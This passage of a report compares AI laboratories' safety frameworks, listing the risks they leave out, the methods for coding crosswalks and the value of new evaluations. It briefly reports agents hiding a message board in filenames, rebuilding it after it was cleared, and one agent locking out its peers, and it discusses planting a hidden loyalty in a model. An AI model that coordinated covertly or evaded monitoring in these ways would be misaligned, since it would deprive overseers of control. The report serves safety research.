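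Real incidents have also involved groups of agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used filenames as a hidden message board, and one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it and that the agents later rebuilt it. Anderson concedes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much being in a group led them to cheat.

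The laboratories measure little of this before release. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards: some basic capability tests for Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Nine public benchmarks cover interacting agents, but all of them run in sandboxes. Cost is an obstacle. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark, but running each one once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

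It is debatable how serious the problem will become. Anderson cites research that found it easy, for now, to prevent bad ideas from spreading between agents. In Anthropic's experiment with agents in conflict over programming languages, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

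The worst outcomes of such failures, large cyberattacks and loss of control, are already on most laboratories' lists. The main thing missing is a requirement to test for those outcomes with groups of agents. Noting in the crosswalk's existing rows whether the tests used one agent or many would be more useful than adding a new row.

### Concentration of power and misuse by insiders

Concentration of power can mean anything from a few companies earning most of the profits to a small group seizing control of a government. The second is more clearly catastrophic. In the past, people who tried to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse. Someone who controlled enough capable AI systems might need far fewer of them.

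A laboratory's own staff and executives are among the people best placed to use its models to seize power, and the usual safeguards work poorly against them. OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. This is good practice, because refusals would hide what the model can do, but an insider with access to that version would face almost no safety refusals. The categories for misaligned AI don't cover this risk, because a model that helps an executive seize power may be doing exactly what it was told.

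No framework in the main table has a threshold for this risk. The nearest evidence is about whether anyone can check the people in charge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Seven scored zero for internal audit of AI risks. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analysis. OpenAI scored better on oversight, because its board can reverse decisions by the company's leaders.

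These scores measure written rules. They don't show whether an executive could secretly train a model to favour one person, or whether anyone would notice. Outsiders could test for both, for example by planting a hidden loyalty in a model and asking an audit team to find it.

A company can restrict and log access to unrestricted models, and let outsiders inspect the logs. One could reasonably object that this risk doesn't belong in a safety framework because the danger lies in politics and corporate control. A company is also a poor judge of its own leaders. But these are better reasons to have someone else measure the risk than to leave it unmeasured.

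### Mental health and emotional dependence

Laboratories study this risk, but outside their frameworks. OpenAI's framework mentions research on emotional well-being in the same passage that places persuasion outside its scope. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. At least one laboratory therefore measures this risk, but no framework ties it to a threshold.

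How severe a risk is depends on whether harms to separate people are added together. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users raised its users' annual suicide rate by one per 100,000. That would cause 10,000 more deaths a year, well within the range that OpenAI calls severe. But no single event would stand out, and California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude these deaths because it requires a single incident.

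An ordinary trial would also miss an effect of this size, because 1,000 volunteers followed for a year would have an average of only 0.01 extra deaths. Researchers would have to measure warning signs that are more common than deaths, such as withdrawal from friends, or compare health records across very large populations.

The main dispute is whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, in which case heavy users would be lonelier even if chatbots did them no harm, and some may benefit from the company. Randomly assigning people to different amounts or styles of use can help separate these explanations, but a trial of a few weeks can't show the effects of years of use.

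### Slow loss of human influence over institutions

People could lose influence over banks, courts or governments even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. A bank might first use a model to advise on loans, then let it decide the easy cases, and finally keep one employee to approve thousands of decisions a day. The employee could still reject a decision but would not have time to look for reasons to. If competitors did the same and were faster and cheaper, no bank could easily go back to having people make the decisions.

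The EU's definition of loss of control doesn't cover this story, because the bank can still direct, modify or shut down its model. Anthropic nonetheless describes a similar future. It expects some institutions to mix people and AI, and others to consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper. It also thinks that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well.

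The severity of this risk is hard to estimate because nobody has defined where useful delegation becomes a dangerous loss of influence. People already delegate decisions to experts and software, often with better results, and they could pass laws to take those decisions back. The risk is serious only if the delegation becomes hard to reverse, and a sceptic and a worried observer would disagree about whether it will.

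Researchers could at least measure reversibility by recording how often a person overrules the system and how long the institution could operate without it. They could also give a reviewer deliberately bad decisions and count how many the reviewer approves. None of the laboratories' frameworks calls for these measurements, and a laboratory can't make most of them alone because its customers own the data.

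### How selection rules leave risks out

Some of these omissions follow from companies' rules for choosing risks. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk counts as measurable only if there are tests that closely track its potential for harm. It can count as net new even if a similar outcome was possible before, if that outcome wasn't possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor.

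OpenAI doesn't explain how each of the four candidates would fare, so the entries below are estimates.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting agents | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Depends on the harm |
| Seizure of power by insiders | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Probably | Possibly irremediable |
| Mental health and dependence | Yes | Partly | Only in total | Arguable | Probably neither |
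| Slow loss of influence | Disputed | Not yet | Possibly | Yes | Possibly irremediable |

A slow risk can still qualify, because the last criterion contains an "or". A gradual loss of influence could qualify if nobody could reverse it. But a company would have to show in advance that the loss was irreversible, and the evidence for that tends to appear after the loss has happened.

Requiring all five criteria is also stricter than it looks. If a dangerous capability had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real chances aren't independent, so this doesn't estimate how much OpenAI misses, but it shows how five sensible criteria can together exclude most of the capabilities they are meant to identify.

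There is still a good case for such rules. A framework can require a company to delay a release or halt development, and such a strong requirement needs a trigger people can recognise. People would argue endlessly over a threshold for "too much human dependence on AI", and it might never bind anyone. Evaluators also have limited time, and OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve.

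Cohere makes a similar argument, leaving out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because the research on them is still too immature. Meta, by contrast, requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable, but does not require it to be measurable, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

This case justifies keeping a vague risk out of the rules on halting development, but not leaving it off every list. OpenAI commits to developing tests for its research categories, so those categories are the obvious place for a serious risk that is hard to measure. However, none of the four candidates has its own research category.

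### SaferAI's scores for finding risks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, using a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked every score for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. For risk identification, which covers how companies find and choose risks, the median was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, while Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 7%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

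Scores for finding new kinds of risk before release were almost all zero, and none was above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might uncover new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding risks it hadn't already thought of. Most companies also gave little or no reason for leaving a risk out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they left out.

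The near-zero result is partly due to how Stelling and colleagues divided their criteria. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests if it finds any. SaferAI credited this under monitoring after release, where Meta and Cohere each scored 50%, while the Future of Life Institute counts it as a way of identifying unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less even on monitoring after release, so dividing the criteria differently would have helped Meta more than the rest.

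The study also covers only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Anthropic published research on open-ended adversarial testing in 2022 but got no credit for it, because its framework didn't commit it to continuing that work. The scores are therefore a fair measure of what companies promise but a weaker measure of what they do. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which predates the requirement to explain how it chose the threats in its Risk Reports. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

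### Allowing for risks nobody has thought of

A company that searches harder for risks will still miss some. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that mature industries plan for missed risks and AI laboratories don't. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but this argument doesn't depend on that belief.

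Under its safety framework, a company decides whether to proceed with a model by checking a list of known dangers. The total risk also includes dangers that aren't on the list. Suppose safeguards reduce the listed risks to 0.5% and the unlisted ones add another 1%. By leaving out the unlisted risks, the company treats them as zero and approves the model as if the total risk were 0.5%, when it is really about 1.5%.

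Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic didn't yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including a figure for unknown risks, and to stop if that total exceeds the expected benefits.

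Judging by their frameworks, the laboratories would reply to this criticism that a company deals with unknown risks by continuing to look for them and updating its list. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic rely on adversarial testing and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Google promises to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe risks, and xAI emphasises more realistic test environments. The EU Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

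This shows that the companies do look for unlisted risks. The main argument still stands, because a search reduces the number of unknown risks but doesn't protect against those that remain. Some safeguards can limit harm from a danger that nobody predicted, such as releasing a model gradually, monitoring all its actions and keeping the ability to withdraw it. A framework could require these safeguards even for models that stay below every threshold.

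Numerical estimates of unknown risks are hard to defend, because two careful people could choose 0.1% and 10% and no test would show who was closer. Past incidents offer a rough check on how complete a risk list is. If a company had 20 serious incidents in a year and six fell outside every category on its list, it would have good reason to doubt that the list was nearly complete. The company could use such a record to tell whether its list was improving, but not to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without precedent.

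One systematic way to search for unlisted risks is the hazard and operability study, which Ziosi and colleagues describe. A team applies simple words such as "more", "less" and "no" to each feature of a system and asks what could go wrong. For an AI model, applying "more" to the number of copies points to failures among interacting agents, and applying it to hours of conversation points to emotional dependence. Applying "no" to human review points to cases such as a bank employee who approves everything the model recommends. Engineers developed the method for systems with clear boundaries, so it may miss harms that arise from several changes at once.

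## Checking that the comparison itself is sound

Even a carefully made crosswalk can show a gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Two people can read the same passage differently, and the rows can be too broad or too narrow. A laboratory may have run a test without publishing it, or changed its framework since it was last checked.

### When two people fill in the same table

To find out how far a table depends on who filled it in, two people can code it separately, choosing a mark for every cell without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they judge whether 100 cells are covered or absent:

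| | Second person: covered | Second person: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: covered | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First person: absent | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cells, so their raw agreement is 0.80, but part of that is luck. Each of them marks 70% of the cells as covered. If they handed out those marks at random, both would choose "covered" for 49% of cells (0.7 × 0.7) and "absent" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

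κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On the scale that most researchers use, 0.52 is "moderate".

These numbers support the claims that the two people applied roughly the same definitions and that about 30% of the cells look empty, since both people arrived at that share. It is much less certain which cells are empty. Of the 30 cells the first person marked absent, the second marked 10 as covered. The kappa is also imprecise, with a rough 95% range of 0.34 to 0.71.

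Kappa drops when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models sorted about 62,000 answers and agreed on 97% of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because the category of interest made up about 5% of the answers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a low kappa in this situation doesn't necessarily mean poor coding. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) mentions a proposed alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to the imbalance.

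For finding gaps, though, the rarer answer, "absent", matters most. Suppose the two people agree that 78 cells are covered and only 2 are absent, and again split the other 20 evenly. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but kappa falls to 0.05 while AC1 is about 0.75. AC1 alone would look reassuring, even though the two people agreed on only 2 of the 22 cells that either of them called absent. Reporting agreement on the absent cells separately is safer.

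Kappa also works only for two people and treats all disagreements as equally serious. On the five-step testing scale, a disagreement between steps 3 and 4 matters less than one between steps 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger disagreements more weight and can handle more than two people. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Low agreement often comes from vague definitions. Two people might disagree about whether Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" includes loss of control, and a written rule would settle such cells. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to pushy users, applied one set of rules to disputed marks. On the two codes that changed most, kappa between the author and another person rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. The author was both coder and judge, so some of the improvement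 may not carry over to new material. A revised rule should be tested on cells that nobody has discussed.

### Language models as coders

System cards can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers may want a language model to do the coding. Three studies compared models with people on similar work. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort passages from 200 large companies' public documents into the MIT repository's 24 risks. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) asked five models to build crosswalks between AI safety policy documents. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) had five models apply 72 codes to messages teachers had sent to an AI assistant.

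Some of the figures below use Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that both coders chose divided by the number that either chose.

| Study and task | Model compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: does a passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Kappa 0.64–0.88 | Kappa 0.43–0.72 |
| Saeri and colleagues: which of the 24 risks? | Jaccard 0.51–0.76 | Jaccard 0.48–0.64 |
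| Semitsu and colleagues: how similar are two documents, from 0 to 5? | Average difference of 1–2 points | Standard deviation of 1 or less in 22 of 30 comparisons |
| Liu and colleagues: which of the 72 codes? | Jaccard 0.30 | Jaccard 0.52 |

The result from Saeri and colleagues is the most relevant and encouraging, since GPT-5.2 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the model received only passages that contained at least one of 165 search terms, so it could not find risks that a company described in other words. People also made the final decision for every company and risk, so the study doesn't show that a model can do the work alone.

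Semitsu and colleagues found that the choice of model substantially changed the crosswalk. They recommend using several models and having people review the drafts. ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted and sorted the activities in each document before the five models compared them, so the test did not capture differences or errors that are likely at that step. The models also received no detailed scoring guide, and stronger models with better instructions might agree more closely with the experts.

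Liu and colleagues show why low agreement with people doesn't always mean that a model did poorly. An education expert compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. When one answer came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several codes, the people agreed with each other on readings that the expert rejected. This was one expert's judgement, but it shows that kappa can't detect a mistake that both coders make. If two people both assume that "sabotage" always includes accidents, they can agree perfectly and still misread Anthropic's August report.

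Some apparent mistakes by models are disputes about the categories. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a model sorted the MIT repository's risks into the repository's seven broad domains with 83% accuracy. One of the risks it was marked wrong on was the use of an ideal system for a purpose its creators didn't intend. The model classified this as misuse and the repository classifies it as a system failure, but many people would agree with the model.

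A model that classifies most cells correctly can still produce a poor list of gaps. Suppose 10 of 100 cells are empty and a model marks each cell correctly 90% of the time. On average, it finds nine of the real gaps and adds nine false ones, so half of the gaps it reports don't exist. A person should therefore check every cell the model marks as empty, and a random sample of the others to look for missed gaps. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) went further and manually reviewed every category a model recommended.

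Models can also fail on particular subjects. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. If a model refuses mostly when the material concerns weapons, and the software records each refusal as "absent", the table will show gaps where they would cause the most alarm. The software therefore needs to record refusals separately from absences.

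Broader conclusions, such as that American companies list more risks than Chinese ones, can also be wrong if they rely on a language model to sort the text. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-sorting tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even the best models led to wrong statistical conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Conclusions drawn from the models' sorting were no safer on tasks where people agreed closely. A researcher who picked a convenient model and prompt could have produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no true effect existed.

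Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but coders can still be tempted to try prompts until one gives the answer they expect. They should settle on the model and the prompt before they see any results. They can also code a small sample by hand. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels used alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

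### How the level of detail changes the gaps

The number of gaps depends on how finely the rows divide a risk. In this invented example, the two laboratories run the same tests throughout.

| Level of detail | Row | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row | Manipulation | Tested | Tested | 0 of 2 |
| Two rows | Mass influence campaigns | Tested | Tested | 1 of 4 |
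| | Manipulation in long conversations | Not tested | Tested | |
| Three rows | Mass influence campaigns | Tested | Tested | 3 of 6 |
| | Long conversations with adults | Not tested | Tested | |
| | Long conversations with children | Not tested | Not tested | |

Manipulation looks fully tested when it has a single row in the table. A quarter of the cells are empty when it is split into two rows, and half are empty with three rows, which include a danger to children that neither laboratory has examined.

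A split is worth making if we can infer little about one part from a result for the other. Children may be easier to manipulate than adults, so the third row is probably justified. Dividing that row again by the child's home town would create hundreds of new gaps, but it probably wouldn't be justified.

Both problems have occurred in real studies. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) arrived at 88% coverage for manipulation by merging loosely related categories. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, a model without fixed categories invented 107 labels for 96 mentions of risk. Many were near-duplicates, and merging the labels left eight themes. Comparing companies by the original labels would have shown differences that were only in the wording.

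Broad rows also tend to raise kappa, because people can't disagree about distinctions that aren't in the table, so high agreement is no reason to prefer a coarse table. It helps to count the gaps at two levels of detail. If a category is empty in the coarse version, all its parts are empty too, however anyone divides it. A gap that appears only in the detailed version needs an argument that the split matters.

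### Tests that outsiders can't see

An empty cell means only that nobody found public evidence of a test by a certain date, not that nobody ran one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for harmful manipulation, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Someone who read only the company's framework could have missed them. The statement didn't include a model name or any results, so it wouldn't raise Google's score of 2 for manipulation, but it would be wrong to call the risk untested.

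A company can also fail to publish results it promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. From the missing card alone, readers couldn't tell whether xAI had skipped the tests or kept the results private.

Published reports can be incomplete. OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise information to protect its intellectual property or security, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Anthropic's public Risk Report left out some examples that METR's reviewers saw.

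Government testing is even harder to trace. Anthropic discussed the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 hacking exercise in its Risk Report because models had attacked real targets. If the exercise had gone smoothly, there might be no public record of it.

Asking the companies helps only a little. Saeri and colleagues reached 173 companies by email and invited them to correct the record or add documents, but only 16 replied. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to add.

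The choice of documents can create the same false impression. Saeri and colleagues found that only 15% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged misalignment as a risk, while 85% acknowledged discrimination. But their study left out model cards, where laboratories report many of their alignment tests, and sampled only publicly traded companies. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what the leading laboratories test, though it is fair evidence about corporate reports.

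A cell should read "no public evidence found" rather than "untested", with a list of the documents searched. A separate mark, "test reported, result withheld", would fit cases such as Google's manipulation studies.

### How a revision changes the table

An accurate table can also become wrong when a laboratory revises its framework. The entries below show what changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's framework. The last three rows come from a comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

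| Risk | Version 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Version 3.0 (22 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Listed as exploratory |
| Cyber offence | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from the pace of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| CBRN | Specific help, such as with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Extra help in "reference scenarios" |

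Only the first change would alter a mark in the main table. The other three risks were "listed" both before and after their thresholds changed, so a company can rewrite most of its thresholds without altering any marks.

Google DeepMind (2025) said the rewrite made its definitions sharper, but Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores because the definitions had become less precise. Stelling and colleagues have the better case on automated research, because outsiders can compare a measurement with "a doubling" more easily than with an unspecified historical rate. But a vaguer public rule doesn't prove that the company's internal rule is weaker.

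Besides its version and date, every cell should record the exact wording behind its mark and the day someone last checked it. The label might read, "Harmful manipulation, listed as exploratory, version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, last checked 1 December 2026." When a company publishes a new framework or model, the old entry should stay in the record but no longer count as current.

Checking once a year isn't enough. If each of the ten documents in the main table changed once a year on average, at random times, there would be only about an 8% chance that all ten stayed the same for three months.

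### Would a common list create common blind spots?

Risk lists are easier to compare when every laboratory uses the same categories, and Ziosi and colleagues see harmonisation between frameworks as a sign of a maturing field. One could object that if every laboratory adopted the same list, they would all overlook whatever it left out. At present, companies can learn of a danger from a category that only one of them uses.

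Some evidence supports this worry. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk and called its categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the later frameworks. But companies outside the five leading developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria, so their documents contain ideas worth keeping. Formal standards could make a shared omission last longer, since the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five years.

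People can compare lists without merging them. Semitsu and colleagues sorted the contents of ten policy documents under 15 shared headings and left the documents unchanged. A crosswalk of the laboratories' risk lists can do the same by showing each company's own wording beside the shared heading.

But the shared headings can have blind spots too. Semitsu and colleagues instructed their model to put every activity under exactly one of the 15 headings, with no option for "none of these". An unusual entry would end up under the nearest heading, where it would no longer stand out. A crosswalk needs a row for entries that fit nowhere, and someone has to read that row regularly. Coders can also label a sample without fixed categories to look for themes the headings miss. *The AI Risk Observatory* did this and found no major theme missing from its ten categories, though the check covered only 100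 mentions.

The reply is weaker if regulators or investors score companies on the shared rows, because companies would then have a reason to work on those rows and neglect the rest. Disclosure rules do change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after reporting became mandatory. Such a change is welcome when the rule measures the right thing, but it could draw effort away from a danger that nobody has listed.

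Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others that match their sector and their role in AI. The EU Code has a similar structure. This structure keeps the lists comparable and allows unusual entries, provided that regulators check the additional risks as seriously as the standard ones.

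## Deciding which gaps are worth paying to fill

An empty cell in a crosswalk shows that evidence is missing, but a new test is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. If a company would release a model or add safeguards regardless of the score, the test can't improve that decision, however severe the risk.

A firm may fail to act on even useful findings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received evaluation findings about its AI agents every two weeks for five months but changed its live system only three times. This suggests that slow repairs held the firm back more than a lack of information did, although it may have bundled many changes into a few updates. If slow repairs were the problem, another test would only have added to the list of known faults.

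### The value of information

Decision theorists measure a test's worth by its value of information, which is the expected loss without the test minus the expected loss with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this value for someone who makes the best possible use of the result, so it is an upper limit for a real company.

In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost the company 100. Safeguards cost 5 and remove the harm. Without a test, the company expects to lose 10 (0.1 × 100) if it releases the model without safeguards and 5 if it adds them, so it adds them.

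Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, and the company adds safeguards to those 170. It releases the other 830 unprotected, including 20 dangerous ones. The total cost is 170 × 5 + 20 × 100 = 2,850, or 2.85 per model. The test therefore saves 5 − 2.85 = 2.15 per model, which is the most the company should pay to run it.

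A second test is worth less than the first. After a negative result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 20 in 830, or 2.4%, so releasing it carries an expected loss of 2.41. A second test of equal quality would cut that loss to 1.07, a gain of 1.34, if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. If it repeated the first test's errors, it would pass the same 20 dangerous models and add nothing.

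A third independent test would also add nothing. Two negative results reduce the chance of danger to about 0.5%, and a positive result on the third test would raise it to only 4.2%. Safeguards that cost 5 are worth buying to prevent a harm of 100 only if the chance of danger is above 5%, so the company would release the model either way.

A new test is usually most useful in a category that has none, provided it is good enough and somebody can act on the results. A category with many tests may still need another if the existing ones share a weakness. For example, five manipulation tests that all use simulated people could be wrong in the same way, and a trial with volunteers might reveal the error.

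Tests in the same cell can also overlap less than they appear to. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google reports nine studies of manipulation with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. A model's success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict its success in another, and the models were least effective on health topics. A test of manipulation in investment decisions therefore leaves much of the risk in other domains unmeasured.

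### How the inputs change the ranking

Each row below changes one number in the example and assumes that the company makes the best use of the result.

| Change | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| Chance of danger is 1% | 1 | 0.735 | 0.265 |
| Chance of danger is 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harm is 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguards cost 20 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
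| Safeguards cost 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test catches only 50% of dangerous models | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A test has no value if the company would add safeguards even after a reassuring result. When the harm rises from 100 to 1,000, the 2.4% chance of danger that remains after a reassuring result becomes too high to release the model unprotected, so the test becomes worthless. It would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models before a reassuring result could justify an unprotected release. Greater severity raises a test's value only while the company would otherwise release the model unprotected, which here means a harm below 50. Above that, the company would add safeguards without the test, so greater severity only increases the expected harm from dangerous models the test misses. Even a test that catches 99% of dangerous models is worth 3.96 when the harm is 100 but only 3.06 when it is 1,000.

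A test's value depends as much on uncertainty as on severity. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is worth something only if the initial chance of danger is between about 0.7% and 19%. It is worth most at 5%, where the company is least sure which choice is better.

How much it is worth paying for better evidence also varies widely between fields. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) examined cases outside AI safety in which benchmark results did not settle a practical decision. For band gaps, which help determine how well a material conducts electricity, taking an extra measurement in each ambiguous case was worthwhile if it cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. For a dataset on toxic chemicals, the limit was only 1.18%.

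For frontier AI, most of these inputs are guesses. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to use evaluation results in wider models of risk. It is therefore better to rank the gaps several times, using different plausible values for the inputs. A test that stays near the top each time is a safer investment than one that ranks first only if the chance of disaster is 5%.

### A procedure for ranking gaps

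Five questions cover the main inputs:

1. Who could act? Name a decision, the person or body that makes it, and a result that would change it.
2. How severe is the harm, including small harms that add up across many people?
3. What evidence exists already, and are the existing tests saturated or likely to share errors?
4. Is a good test feasible?
5. What would it cost to build the test and run it on each new model?

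The first question is who could act on a test's results, because if nobody would use them, the test has no value and the other four criteria don't need to be scored. Adding up all five scores is a mistake, because a test whose results nobody would use could still get full marks for severity, lack of evidence, feasibility and cost.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) offers four criteria for feasibility: a test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate closely to the risk, and follow sound measurement practice. Mougan and colleagues, who include EU AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, also consider how intrusive a test is. A test that requires access to a company's most sensitive systems can be burdensome even if it uses little computing power.

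The table applies the procedure to five possible tests. The entries are judgements, and other people could reasonably rank some of them differently.

| Possible test | Severity | Present evidence | Feasibility | Cost | Who could act | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks in automated AI research | High | Saturated tests and a disputed threshold | Good | High | Laboratories | High |
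| Manipulation trials with volunteers | Possibly high | A saturated simulation and some human studies | Good, within ethical limits | Moderate | Laboratories and the EU AI Office | High |
| Existing cyber and control tests, run with groups of agents | High | A few tests | Good in sandboxes | High | Laboratories | High |
| Search for a hidden loyalty planted in a model | High | Very little | Uncertain | Moderate | Boards and governments | Medium |
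| Another fixed set of toxic prompts | Usually low per incident | Plentiful | Good | Low | Laboratories | Low |

Pressure on a company would do more to fill some gaps than research money would. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus from those where companies have failed to follow an accepted practice. If a laboratory hasn't run a good test that already exists, paying for a new one wastes money. A regulator or customer could instead ask the laboratory to run the test and publish the result.

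A test's useful life also affects whether it is worth building. Suppose the test in the example costs 10 to build and 0.5 to run. Each use then brings a net gain of 1.65, so the test recovers its building cost on the seventh model. If the test is saturated after five models, it won't recover that cost.

A newly funded benchmark could realistically soon become too easy for AI models. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, after a call in November 2023. Government institutes in the UK and US used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, yet an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of its five categories. Coefficient Giving asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer in a later call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, which has since closed.

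Coefficient Giving also wanted tests that could rule a risk in, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many easier tests can only rule a risk out when a model fails them, because passing is little evidence that the model could cause such harm.

### When another instrument is better

Some harms become visible only after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only once the system was public. No list of test prompts can include every such trick, so companies also need to monitor systems after release.

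Monitoring works best when a harm leaves a recognisable pattern and somebody can stop it early, as with the coordinated influence campaigns that OpenAI prefers to monitor. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be catastrophic.

Incident reporting suits harms that happen outside the developer's view, such as two companies' agents disrupting each other's work. It helps most when events are frequent enough to show a pattern and the people who report them don't expect punishment.

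Field studies are more useful than a benchmark for measuring emotional dependence or the slow loss of human influence over institutions. Researchers would have to follow people or organisations for months or years, preferably with a comparison group. A company could still change its product in response to the results, but the change would come too late for the earliest users.

Tests for nuclear weapons risks need to be classified, since a realistic public test would reveal dangerous information. A government laboratory could run the test and tell the developer only whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The public would have to trust that result without seeing the questions.

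### Reserving costly tests for capable models

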